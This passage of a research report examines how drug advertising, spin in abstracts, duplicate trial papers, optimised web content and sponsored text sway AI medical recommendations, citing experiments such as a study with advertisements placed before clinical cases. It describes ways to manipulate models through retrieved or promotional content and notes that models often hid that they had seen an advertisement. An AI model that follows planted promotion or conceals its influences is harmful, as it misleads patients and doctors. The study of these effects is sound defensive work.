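Yun and colleagues then tried several prompts on the cancer abstracts, and later on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The figures show how much spin raised the benefit rating.

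| What the model received | Cancer abstracts | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then rate | 1.14 | Some improvement, but less than for cancer |
| Clinicians, for comparison | 0.71 | Not tested |

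Having the models look for spin first removed about two-thirds of the effect in cancer. The weaker results elsewhere may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in the second set and may have left some spin in. The models in the study are also several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

Spin also carried over into summaries for patients. The 22 models rewrote each abstract in language suitable for a ten-year-old, and three models then rated the summaries. Summaries of the spun cancer abstracts scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher for benefit, depending on the rating model. No patients took part, so it is unclear how much the summaries would mislead a human reader.

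### One trial, several papers

When one trial produces several papers, Cochrane, which produces many systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link the papers and count the trial once.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models do this. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the model already had the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers then offered it two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

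When asked which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, the researchers added one paper at a time and asked the model to assess the combined evidence. It wrongly marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same mistake every time with an asthma drug and a kidney drug, even though it had correctly identified the independent trial for each drug.

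In all 45 control tests, which added either an exact copy of a passage or nothing new, GPT-5.5 correctly treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. But it did not recognize the repetition in a second paper with a new title and a different analysis, which is how repetition usually appears in medical journals.

In two further cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. In each case, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. An instruction that works for one model may therefore not work for another, so a hospital would have to test it on the product it uses.

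The full study covers 14 clinical claims, only some of which test this point. The repeated attempts show how stable an answer is, not how common the problem is across medicine. The researchers measured how a model classified the evidence but did not ask which drug it would then recommend.

### Five papers against two trials

Suppose the maker of drug A runs one trial with 400 patients and publishes five papers from it. Drug B has two independent trials, each with 400 patients and one paper. Every trial finds the same effect, 0.30 standard deviations better than placebo. With 200 patients per arm, each trial has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10.

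Combining *n* independent trials of equal size divides the standard error by √*n*. Drug B's standard error falls to 0.10/√2 = 0.071, while drug A's stays at 0.10 because there is only one trial. A reader who mistakes the five papers for five trials would calculate 0.10/√5 = 0.045.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 2 |
| Trials | 1 | 2 |
| Patients | 400 | 800 |
| 95% confidence interval, counting trials | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
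| 95% confidence interval, counting papers | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.44 |

Drug B has the more precise evidence when trials are counted. Counting papers instead makes drug A appear to have 2,000 patients behind it, which puts it ahead of drug B even though none of the published numbers are false.

The error is larger still in judging whether the result was luck. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of producing a significant favourable result in a single trial. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600, and in five it is about 1 in 100 million. With drug A's five papers the chance is still 1 in 40, because a fluke in the trial would appear in all of them.

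Retrieval can make this worse. Suppose a system chooses five of these seven papers at random, all equally relevant, and passes them to the model. Only 10 of the 21 possible selections include both of drug B's trials. The other 11, or 52%, leave out at least one. Instructing the model to group papers by trial would stop it from overcounting drug A's evidence but could not restore a missing trial of drug B. To prevent that omission, the system would have to group the papers by trial before choosing which to retrieve.

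### Evidence that ought to raise doubts

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how strange a trial report must be before a model questions it. They took 203 clinical questions from Cochrane reviews and the trial reports that answered them. In each version, they replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas, and left the trial results unchanged. Nine models then judged whether the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain.

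Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the original trials supported for the original drug. Telling the models to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference, but telling them to be sceptical helped a little. Even then, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

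Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One suggested that a SIM card in a trial report might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. When another model warned two small models that the evidence was implausible, they recognized the problem more often but rarely changed their conclusions.

These results seem to conflict with the X-ray experiments, whose designers avoided blatant errors because models tended to correct them. One possible reason is that Mo and colleagues altered every document the model received, so nothing it read contradicted the altered claims. Their questions also asked what the supplied studies showed, and a faithful summary of an absurd trial is arguably the right answer. Mo and colleagues do not claim that models should always reject such evidence. But a model that accepts a trial of mustard gas at face value is unlikely to flag that drug A's trial used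 too low a dose of drug B.

A trial's methods can also lead models to trust it more than its numbers justify. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of how common a disease was in a county. The researchers varied one source's message and measured how far each model's estimate moved toward that source's estimate. When the source gave no support for its claim and the other three disagreed, it had little influence. Adding a plausible description of methods gave it much more influence, and adding valid statistics as well increased its influence further. Using impossible statistics instead of valid ones still produced about 74% of that further increase.

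One impossible statistic was a confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customer accounts. All six models nearly always spotted this error when they reviewed the claim by itself. They spotted a subtler error in a marketing example in at most 23% of reviews, so some failures reflect missing knowledge.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The checklist reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed the suspect source). But its reliance on valid statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Published trials seldom contain impossible numbers, and none of the sources was a medical paper. Still, the experiment suggests that prompts that simply tell a model to be critical may also reduce the influence of sound trials.

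### How far a result should change an estimate

Even a model that accepts only sound evidence has to decide how much weight to give each result. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 related experimental results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that the model does not see.

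They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time, yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. For example, a model that gives 30% to a true hypothesis and 10% to a false one ranks them correctly, but its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25. The models' probabilities were generally too low, as in this example.

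The models also changed their estimates more than the results justified, and their answers depended on the order of the results. Both faults could help a company with many papers about one drug, although Igoe and colleagues tested laboratory and genetic data, not clinical trials. Training an open model on tens of thousands of these forecasts lowered its Brier score to 0.177 in the best version. When the researchers left one field out of training, the model kept much of its calibration in that field but not its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A medical model would therefore probably need similar training on clinical trials.

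*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), based on 45,134 clinical claims, reports that researchers can read the strength of the evidence from a model's internal representations but not from the grades the model gives.

### Whether models use funding statements

Researchers could test simply and directly whether a paper's funder affects a model's rating of it by giving the model the same abstract with a drug company as the funder, with a public funder, and with no funder named, then comparing the ratings. No published experiment appears to have done this with a language model and clinical papers. Tests that place labelled drug advertisements before a question don't measure this effect, because an advertisement is not a trial result.

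Pradhan and Goley came closest to testing whether disclosing a personal stake matters. Three of the four sources each disclosed one in half the conversations, such as having both built the analysis and brought in the deal under discussion. But the main results combine conversations with and without these disclosures, so they do not show whether the disclosures made a difference.

Models can at least find funding information. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes InfluenceMapper, which extracted disclosed financial ties from 2,046 studies on whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. A person then identified 320 of the named organisations as belonging to industry or having industry funding. The experiments on spin and repeated trials give little reason to think a model would take such ties into account without being asked. A system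 that retrieves only abstracts may not receive this information, since the funding statement often appears at the end of the full article.

Doctors do not set a clear standard either. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, described in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non-Industry-Funded Trials*, internists read abstracts of invented trials that differed only in the funder. They rated the methods as weaker when the funder was a drug company. Yet *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) found that disclosing industry funding did not change how credible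 Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial.

Tests of language models should also use invented trials, because a model may remember a real trial and who paid for it. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues found in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* that a paper's real identifier could trigger a model's prior knowledge, which sometimes competed with the text of the abstract.

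### Should a model discount sponsored trials?

Lundh's team found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often, and that the usual checks on trial methods did not explain why. This is the case for giving sponsored studies less weight. A model that judged only the methods would give most sponsored trials the top rating, and it would miss unpublished trials.

Opponents of a discount can argue that it would affect a lot of evidence. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage company trial and an average of about £1.3 million for trials funded by the UK's public health research institute. Public funders could hardly afford to repeat all the company trials. A discount would also need a definition of sponsorship. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical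 trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials had industry funding, 59% had industry authors and 47% involved industry analysts.

The disagreement is largely about why sponsored trials succeed more often. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, so half of independent trials are favourable. Suppose also that 64% of sponsored trials are favourable, which matches Lundh's ratio for efficacy results. Companies might get this higher rate by biasing their trials or by testing better drugs. The percentages below are invented to fit these figures.

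| Type of trial | Drugs that work | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Favourable overall | Chance the drug works, given a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Sponsored, biased trials | 50% | 88% | 40% | 64% | 69% |
| Sponsored, better drugs | 73% | 80% | 20% | 64% | 92% |

A favourable sponsored trial deserves less trust than an independent one if bias explains the gap, but its result is more likely to be right if companies choose better drugs. A model cannot work out from the ratio alone which adjustment to make. Oostrom's comparisons of identical psychiatric drugs suggest that sponsorship itself affects results, so some discount seems justified for psychiatric drugs, but her estimate may not apply to heart or cancer drugs.

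Judging studies only by their methods avoids this problem, but the model must be able to judge methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could check trial reports against CONSORT, a standard checklist of what such reports should contain, and concluded that they were not reliable enough to work alone. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, describe earlier results on how well models judge bias as mixed and note that experts are also inconsistent.

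A fixed discount on sponsored evidence could also penalise companies that disclose their funding while missing ghostwritten papers whose real source is hidden. It could favour older drugs with publicly funded trials over newer ones, whether or not the older drugs are better, which would profit the older drugs' makers.

A more defensible approach is to treat sponsorship as a reason for specific checks. For drug A, the system could look up whether the comparator dose was normal, whether the primary outcome matches the registered one, and whether any registered trials have no published results. Slides from the US National Academies propose machine-readable records of funding and conflicts of interest, which would let researchers estimate which ties predict bias and adjust for them. Until such estimates exist, discounting sponsored evidence is easiest to justify where the checks are impossible,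 as with an unregistered trial whose protocol the company has not released.

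## Advertising and optimised content in AI health answers

A drug maker can influence what an AI system answers about its drug without running a trial, by writing web pages for the system to find or buying advertising space beside the answer. Patients already use these systems to research medicines. EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition* cites a January 2026 survey in which four in ten US consumers who search with AI tools used them to research drugs.

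### What optimisation changes in a page

Generative engine optimisation grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to move a page up a list of links so that more people click on it. Someone who reads an AI answer may never open a page, so the optimiser wants the system to pick the page and repeat its message even if nobody visits it.

Content optimisers try to meet the same two conditions as attackers of retrieval systems. To get a page retrieved, they use a question that patients ask as the heading, keep each paragraph to one subject, and put the message in text instead of an image. To get the model to follow the page, they add features that make the text look like evidence, such as numbers, named experts and references.

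Suppose the website for drug A opens with the slogan "Drug A. Live your life." This gives an AI system little to use in an answer. An agency might replace it with "Which drug should I start for high blood pressure? Many doctors start with drug A, which lowered systolic pressure by 12 points in a trial of 400 adults." Every word could be true, but drugs B, C and D may lower it just as much, and drug A's manufacturer has no reason to mention them. A patient who reads the AI answer may see the figure without seeing the sales page it came from.

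The step from there to fabrication can be short. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI product recommendations, used sample skincare claims of three strengths. The weakest appeal to authority was "Formulated with dermatologist input." The middle one added a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people, and the strongest added a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, an award, and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists. A real company would need more facts to support each stronger version, but a model that reads only the product description cannot tell whether the claims are true.

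### What agencies offer drug makers

Agencies that sell this work publish a lot about why drug makers need it, but their pages are evidence of little beyond what the agencies sell.

In *Health AI Assistants*, the consultancy Artefact warns drug makers about "loss of narrative control" and "brand invisibility". It says that when AI tools do not find a brand's own content, they use the drug's scientific name instead. A question about allergy relief is more likely to produce "cetirizine 10mg" than a brand name, which could bypass years of advertising spending. Patients might not see brand invisibility as a problem, since generic cetirizine contains the same active ingredient and usually costs less.

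The public relations agency 5W sells a measure it calls the Citation Gap, which compares a brand's rank for television advertising with its rank for citations in AI answers. A company that ranks third for television and twelfth for citations has a gap of nine places. 5W presumably also offers to help close the gap. The television figures come from commercial tracking firms, but 5W describes the citation figures as "modeled", so a buyer cannot easily tell how much of the ranking is based on collected AI answers.

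5W's index ranks Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk highest among 25 drug makers. Everything-PR's *Pharma Spent $8 Billion on TV. The Chatbox Cited Eli Lilly Anyway* concludes that television spending does not predict which companies AI systems cite. Everything-PR discloses that it and 5W have the same owners, and the conclusion suits 5W, which sells an alternative to television advertising. Public interest in the companies' drugs could explain much of the ranking without any optimisation, since EMARKETER links the leaders' share of citations to drugs such as Zepbound, a weight-loss treatment.

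Other firms sell monitoring of AI answers. Resolver's *How AI Search is Changing Pharma Marketing Risk After Launch* offers drug makers a report based on pharmaceutical questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and warns that patients and doctors are reading "an answer your team never reviewed". Drug makers have a legitimate interest in knowing when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of one of their drugs or leaves out a dangerous interaction, and their own product page may be the most accurate text on the subject.

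The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Market Europe (2026) advised the industry to pay careful attention to health functions in chatbots, and noted that Google had withdrawn some AI health summaries that experts called dangerous. The best argument for optimisation is that clear, correct and well-indexed information from a manufacturer could make such answers safer. But a page that clearly states a drug's dose can use the same techniques to present the drug's advantages.

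### Evidence that optimised wording works

Some of the clearest measurements come from outside medicine. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that choose between software tools by reading short descriptions. In one experiment, the agents chose between a tool with a neutral description and one with an optimised description. Three models chose the optimised tool in 40 out of 40 trials for web search, online shopping and restaurant lookup.

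The experiment also tested a "sponsored" label on the optimised description. The label reduced how often four models chose that description by 26 to 34 percentage points, but four of the five models still chose it more than half the time. If health AI systems behave the same way, requiring drug A's maker to label its pages would reduce the advantage of optimised wording without removing it.

A second experiment varied the strength of the wording over five levels, with six models and 5,400 trials. The largest change came at the first step up from the lowest level, and stronger wording did not always increase the effect. A page that reads like a patient leaflet might therefore have most of the effect of a page full of superlatives, and it would attract less attention from a moderator or regulator.

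Clinical questions differ from these tests because a model usually knows more about blood-pressure drugs than about an unfamiliar software tool, and an AI health system reads guidelines and clinical trials alongside the promotional page. The results are also exploratory, as the researchers did not preregister that part of the study. The order of the options also affected the results, with Claude choosing the second-listed tool in 74% of trials.

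### An advertisement placed before the question

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, ran the largest test described here of how drug advertising affects AI health answers. They published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Their four controlled experiments used 12 models and 33 clinical scenarios and produced 258,559 responses, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026).

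Each model received a clinical case written by a doctor and, in the main comparison, had to recommend one of four named drugs. Some copies of the case came immediately after a real advertisement for one of those drugs, clearly labelled as advertising, but the patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The business publication Inc. Russia notes that the advertisement gave information about the drug without telling the model to recommend it, so the experiment did not rely on the hidden instructions that some attacks use.

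| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Advertised drug chosen, no advertisement | 35.0% |
| Advertised drug chosen, advertisement before the case | 47.6% |
| Advertisement's claims repeated in written answers that chose the drug | 52.7% |
| Advertisement's claims repeated in other written answers | 19.4% |
| Written answers that mentioned the advertisement | 29.9% |
| Recommendations of unsupported supplements or an inferior drug | No clear change |

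The advertisement raised the share of answers naming the advertised drug by 12.6 percentage points. Without it, 65% of answers named one of the other three drugs, so the advertisement switched about one in five of those answers (12.6 divided by 65). This is a net figure, because some answers may have moved the other way.

The effect varied widely around the average. In four combinations of model and scenario, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with it. Such complete reversals were rare, since 12 models and 33 scenarios give at most 396 combinations. A preprint of the study also compared developers, and Inc. Russia reports its average increases as 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's.

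Susceptibility to advertisements varied between models, so it is not a fixed property of the technology. The results do not explain why some models were less susceptible. The cause could be their training, a general tendency to ignore labelled promotion, or stronger prior associations with the drugs in these scenarios. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and a developer's next release might behave differently, so a hospital could not safely choose a model on the basis of the developer's name.

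ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that advertising generally had little effect on the models when the product lacked evidence or was clinically inferior. This fits the X-ray experiments and is good news for patient safety. It also means that advertising works best when the resulting answer contains no medical error, so a check for such errors would not flag it. Omar said in a statement that he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared".

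The repeated claims are harder to interpret than the choice of drug, because an answer that recommends drug A will normally give reasons for it, and the advertisement will have used the best ones. Some overlap would therefore occur even if the model had never been shown the advertisement. It is more troubling that only 29.9% of the written answers mentioned the advertisement. In the rest, a patient who read only the answer would not learn that the model had been shown one.

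The advertisement always appeared directly before the question, so the study did not test the most common commercial routes. Of the two conditions for retrieval, the researchers guaranteed the first and measured the second. If a system retrieved drug A's promotional page for 20% of relevant questions and the page had the same 12.6-point effect, the overall gain would be about 2.5 points (0.20 × 12.6). It could be smaller, because a retrieved page competes with the other documents the system finds. The study did not test advertisements in training data, and Inc. Russia adds that it did not test the advertising systems of real chatbots, which may never pass an advertisement to the model.

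The researchers did not measure whether the answers affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026) reports that they next plan to study how people and AI systems interact on real clinical cases. They want developers to compare answers with and without promotional content, disclose any advertising a system has received, and keep such material separate from clinical advice.

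Users may be able to protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, outside medicine, with 12 models. A user's request for a comparison, about 30 tokens long, removed the sponsor's advantage in every model. Such a request does not help when the sponsored product is harmful, an exception that worried the researchers. A doctor who asks for a table of all suitable blood-pressure drugs may therefore get a fairer answer than one who asks for a single recommendation. But someone who does not know that a sponsor is involved has little reason to ask for one.

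### A preference for branded and visible drugs

Omar's team added an advertisement and measured the change. A study in *Nature Health*, published on 26 October 2026, examined what models recommend without any added content. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University led it, with colleagues from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The Italian news agency AGI describes the design in some detail in *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026).

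The researchers combined 123 pairs of a disease and an active ingredient with 1,440 social and demographic patient profiles to create 177,120 simulated cases. Google's MedGemma and Gemini 3.1 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each recommended up to three FDA-approved products per case, giving about 883,000 answers in total. Because each case specified the ingredient, the models chose between products with the same active substance, such as the original brand and its generic copies.

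Each pair had an average of 5.5 approved products, but the most frequent first choice received 97.5% of first-choice recommendations on average, or about 1,404 of the 1,440 patient profiles. The favoured products were mostly brands, and they tended to be more visible in Google searches and to have their own Wikipedia pages. The models were less likely to recommend products that the FDA had approved more recently or that doctors prescribed more often. Some recommended products were no longer on the market.

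Such strong concentration may be specific to the choice between products. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited AI recommendations for mental health in 35,055 open-ended responses, with the choice of drug left open. For the median condition, the most-recommended drug option appeared in 60% of responses, and 11 options each appeared in at least 5%. The 60% is not directly comparable with the percentage for products because they count different things, but together they suggest that models vary more in which treatment they recommend than in which company's version they name.

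Ueda's team also estimated the potential cost of this preference by simulating US purchases that followed the models' recommendations and comparing them with real prescriptions, using ingredients with complete price data. Annual costs were about $55.6 million, or 1,019%, higher in the simulation, which implies a rise from about $5.5 million to about $61 million. The simulation leaves out much of what happens between a prescription and a purchase. For example, US pharmacists can often supply a generic when a doctor has written the brand name.

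*Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов, потому что ИИ, кажется, хочет, чтобы вы*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, adds that the recommendations matched real prescriptions in 29.7% of answers and that the models picked the most expensive option 74.5% of the time. AGI's longer account gives neither figure, so both should be treated with more caution than the rest.

None of this proves that a company tried to influence the models. As naTemat's *AI faworyzuje popularne leki. Konsekwencje dla pacjentów mogą być poważne* points out, the researchers found a link between online visibility and recommendations, not a cause. A model that simply reflected the amount of text about each product would favour brands. The original product usually reaches the market years before its copies, so doctors, patients and journalists have written more about it. A generic often goes by the name of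 its ingredient, and an article about the ingredient rarely names the manufacturer.

A company running a campaign aimed at AI systems would have little reason to promote discontinued products. Old text in the training data explains those recommendations much better, and would also explain why the models neglected newer products.

Money may still have played a part. Drug makers have paid for decades of advertising to doctors and the public, and some of a brand's visibility surely comes from that. A model can pass on the advantage of those campaigns even though nobody designed them to influence models. To isolate the effect of visibility, researchers would have to change a product's visibility while keeping everything else the same, which an observational study cannot do.

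The finding also seems to contradict Artefact's warning that AI answers replace brands with scientific names, but both could be right. The word "cetirizine" can fully answer a question about allergy relief, whereas Ueda's team gave the ingredient and asked for a product, which invites a brand name. An agency can therefore find answers that leave out brands even though the models prefer brands under other conditions.

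When the researchers asked for generic or cheaper drugs, the models' recommendations shifted toward them. This changed which products came first, but the recommendations still concentrated on a small set.

### OpenEvidence, a tool that drug makers pay for

OpenEvidence is a free AI search tool for doctors that makes most of its money from advertising. A doctor types a clinical question and gets an answer that cites journals and guidelines. The company states that 65% of US doctors use it, but Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) stresses that this figure has not been independently measured. The article also reports more than 42 million questions in September 2026.

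Drug and device makers pay for short video advertisements on OpenEvidence that match what a doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. In MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?*, chief executive Daniel Nadler explains that the system needs a few seconds to find evidence. The advertisement plays during that wait and disappears once the answer is ready. The company can also use data on a doctor's activity on the platform to tailor advertisements to their specialty and interests.

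Estimates of the company's revenue are hard to reconcile. *OpenEvidence*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) at $150 million at the end of 2025 and $300 million in July 2026. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives expected advertising revenue of $400 million to $500 million for 2026. If revenue grew steadily between Sacra's two dates, the company earned about $130 million in the first seven months of 2026. To reach even $400 million, it would need to earn $270 million in the last five months, an annualised rate of nearly $650 million. Either growth has been extremely fast or the two figures measure different things, such as money received and contracts signed.

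The exact total is uncertain, but at September's volume, $400 million to $500 million a year would be between 80 cents and a dollar per question.

OpenEvidence states that advertisers do not influence its answers. Its advertising policy, last dated August 2024, describes an "impenetrable separation" between the two and calls the answering and advertising systems "fully unconnected" (OpenEvidence, 2024). The policy also lets the company accept "native advertisements", which are styled like the content around them, and a click may lead to a sponsored content area on the platform itself. The company can change the policy at any time by posting a new version.

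| What OpenEvidence states | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Advertisers cannot influence answers | Whether answers to one question differ when different advertisements appear; not how the system works inside |
| Advertisements are clearly marked | Any user can look |
| Answers draw only on peer-reviewed literature | The cited papers and their funding statements; not the papers that the system found and left out |
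| 65% of US doctors use it | Nothing directly; outside surveys could give a rough idea |

If the advertising system and the system that writes the answers are unconnected, the answer to a question about high blood pressure should name drug A first equally often whether the doctor has just seen an advertisement for drug A, for drug B or for an unrelated device. Outsiders could test this by recording the advertisements and comparing the answers, although they could not choose which advertisement appears and would need to repeat the questions many times. The test could detect an influence from the advertisement on the screen, but it would miss an arrangement that favoured a large advertiser in every answer, because the answers would not differ from one advertisement to another.

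Existing evaluations test accuracy, so they would not reveal whether a tool favours one suitable drug over another. A *Nature Medicine* study in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence and another medical tool with three general models on 500 questions of medical knowledge, 500 items on agreement with clinical criteria, and 100 real questions from doctors. Exame reports that the general models did better on all three. A letter in the same journal in September questioned how far the study's conclusions went. The Mayo Clinic found OpenEvidence accurate on five patient cases, but Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l’app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026) notes that Mayo is an investor in the company.

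The Omar study did not test OpenEvidence either. Its models read the advertisement, whereas OpenEvidence says that only the doctor sees its advertisements. There, the concern is that advertising could influence the doctor directly. A doctor might see an advertisement for drug A, read an accurate answer that lists four suitable drugs, and choose drug A because the name is fresh in mind, even though the advertisement was kept separate from the answer. This is ordinary advertising, but unusually well timed, and an investor in the company told MedCity News that it gives drug makers "more precise targeting than other channels".

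Nadler defends the advertising model in Portfolio's *Három hónap alatt megduplázta értékét az orvosok ChatGPT-je* (2026), arguing that it lets the tool spread faster and more widely than subscriptions would. Much American care takes place in small practices with no IT department and no budget for expensive software. A free tool gives a rural doctor the same answers as a specialist at a large hospital. The company also has a commercial reason not to favour advertisers in its answers, since doctors who noticed could stop using the tool.

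OpenEvidence's choice of sources protects against some of the tactics described earlier. According to its January 2026 press release, OpenEvidence answers exclusively from peer-reviewed medical literature and trains only on medical journals and data, which should keep out optimised product pages and supplement sellers' blogs. The restriction does not keep out a ghostwritten review in a respected journal or five papers from one trial, so a drug maker can still pay for some of the literature behind an answer, even if it cannot pay for the answer itself.

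Critics worry less that advertisers will buy answers outright than that advertising will gradually influence them. The Italian newspaper Avvenire accepts that nobody claims advertising chooses the treatments, but argues that a tool's sources of income sooner or later shape its priorities. It adds that patients have always been entitled to know whom their adviser answers to. In *Advertising and large language models*, published in an ophthalmology journal, Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) write that people increasingly trust medical advice from language models, and that advertising, whether overt or subtle, may change patients' choices through that advice.

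Gradual influence from advertisers is difficult to prove or rule out. A company could decline to add a feature that shows the cheapest equivalent drug without altering any answer, and its reasons might never become public. The argument therefore rests more on incentives than on observed harm, and the company has an opposing incentive to keep doctors' trust. Which incentive is stronger may depend on whether doctors would notice a small bias.

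Doctors probably would not notice it by checking citations. SoylentNews, relaying a May 2026 report by NBC News, writes that most doctors interviewed opened the sources only when an answer was unexpected. A recommendation of drug A for high blood pressure would be expected. Inc. Russia cites a more reassuring November 2026 survey of 3,379 US physicians by Doximity, a rival network for doctors, which found that two-thirds regularly verify medical information from AI. But checking that drug A is suitable would not show a doctor why it came first.

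Hospitals have begun to adopt OpenEvidence officially. Mount Sinai (2026) announced in March that its clinicians, including nurses and pharmacists, would be able to open it from within patients' electronic records. Eight months later, Mount Sinai researchers recommended that health systems compare AI answers with and without promotional content. A hospital buying such a tool is better placed than an outsider to ask for that comparison, since it can make the test a condition of the contract.

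### Whether a company has done it deliberately

Showing that a drug or device maker deliberately poisoned an AI system would require evidence that the text was false or misleading, that the company was behind it, and that the company meant AI systems to learn from it or retrieve it. Each known case lacks evidence for at least one of these points.

| Case | False or misleading text | Drug maker behind it | Aimed at AI systems |
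|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth's ghostwritten articles | Yes, on the risks of hormones | Yes | No, at doctors |
| Bixonimania | Yes, entirely invented | No, a researcher | Yes, as a test |
| Optimisation that agencies sell | Not shown | Agencies offer it to drug makers | Yes |

The *Nature Health* result shows a preference but not who, if anyone, caused it. The health-care scenarios from Abtahi and colleagues were projections. Nothing in these studies, the agencies' sales material or OpenEvidence's documents shows a drug or device maker deliberately planting false text for AI systems.

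The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it has not happened. Wyeth's agency proposed its publication plan in 1997, and Fugh-Berman's reconstruction from court documents appeared in 2010. Without the lawsuits, outsiders would still have only the articles, each with an academic's name on it. Companies have been able to target web-searching chatbots for only a few years, and an improper contract from 2025 might take as long to become public as Wyeth's plan did.

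## Tracing and filtering sources before a model uses them

Proof that a company planted a text may take a decade to surface, so developers of a clinical AI system have to judge each document by what they can see when it arrives. Asking the finished model where a claim came from is a poor substitute. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply the missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages. In 55.4% of 24,518 answers, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 14.9% of answers were right in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of their answers naming a paper that could not be found and 31.8% fully correct. None of the models could search the web, whereas a system that retrieves documents can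 at least show which ones it used.

Developers usually check a new document against a list of permitted sources, then run software that removes duplicates and poorly written text. They can also check journal articles against lists of retractions, trial registers and records of payments.

### Permitted sources

A hospital can limit its assistant to approved guidelines and licensed journals, much as OpenEvidence uses only peer-reviewed literature. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Limiting an assistant to approved sources would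 exclude those providers' pages.

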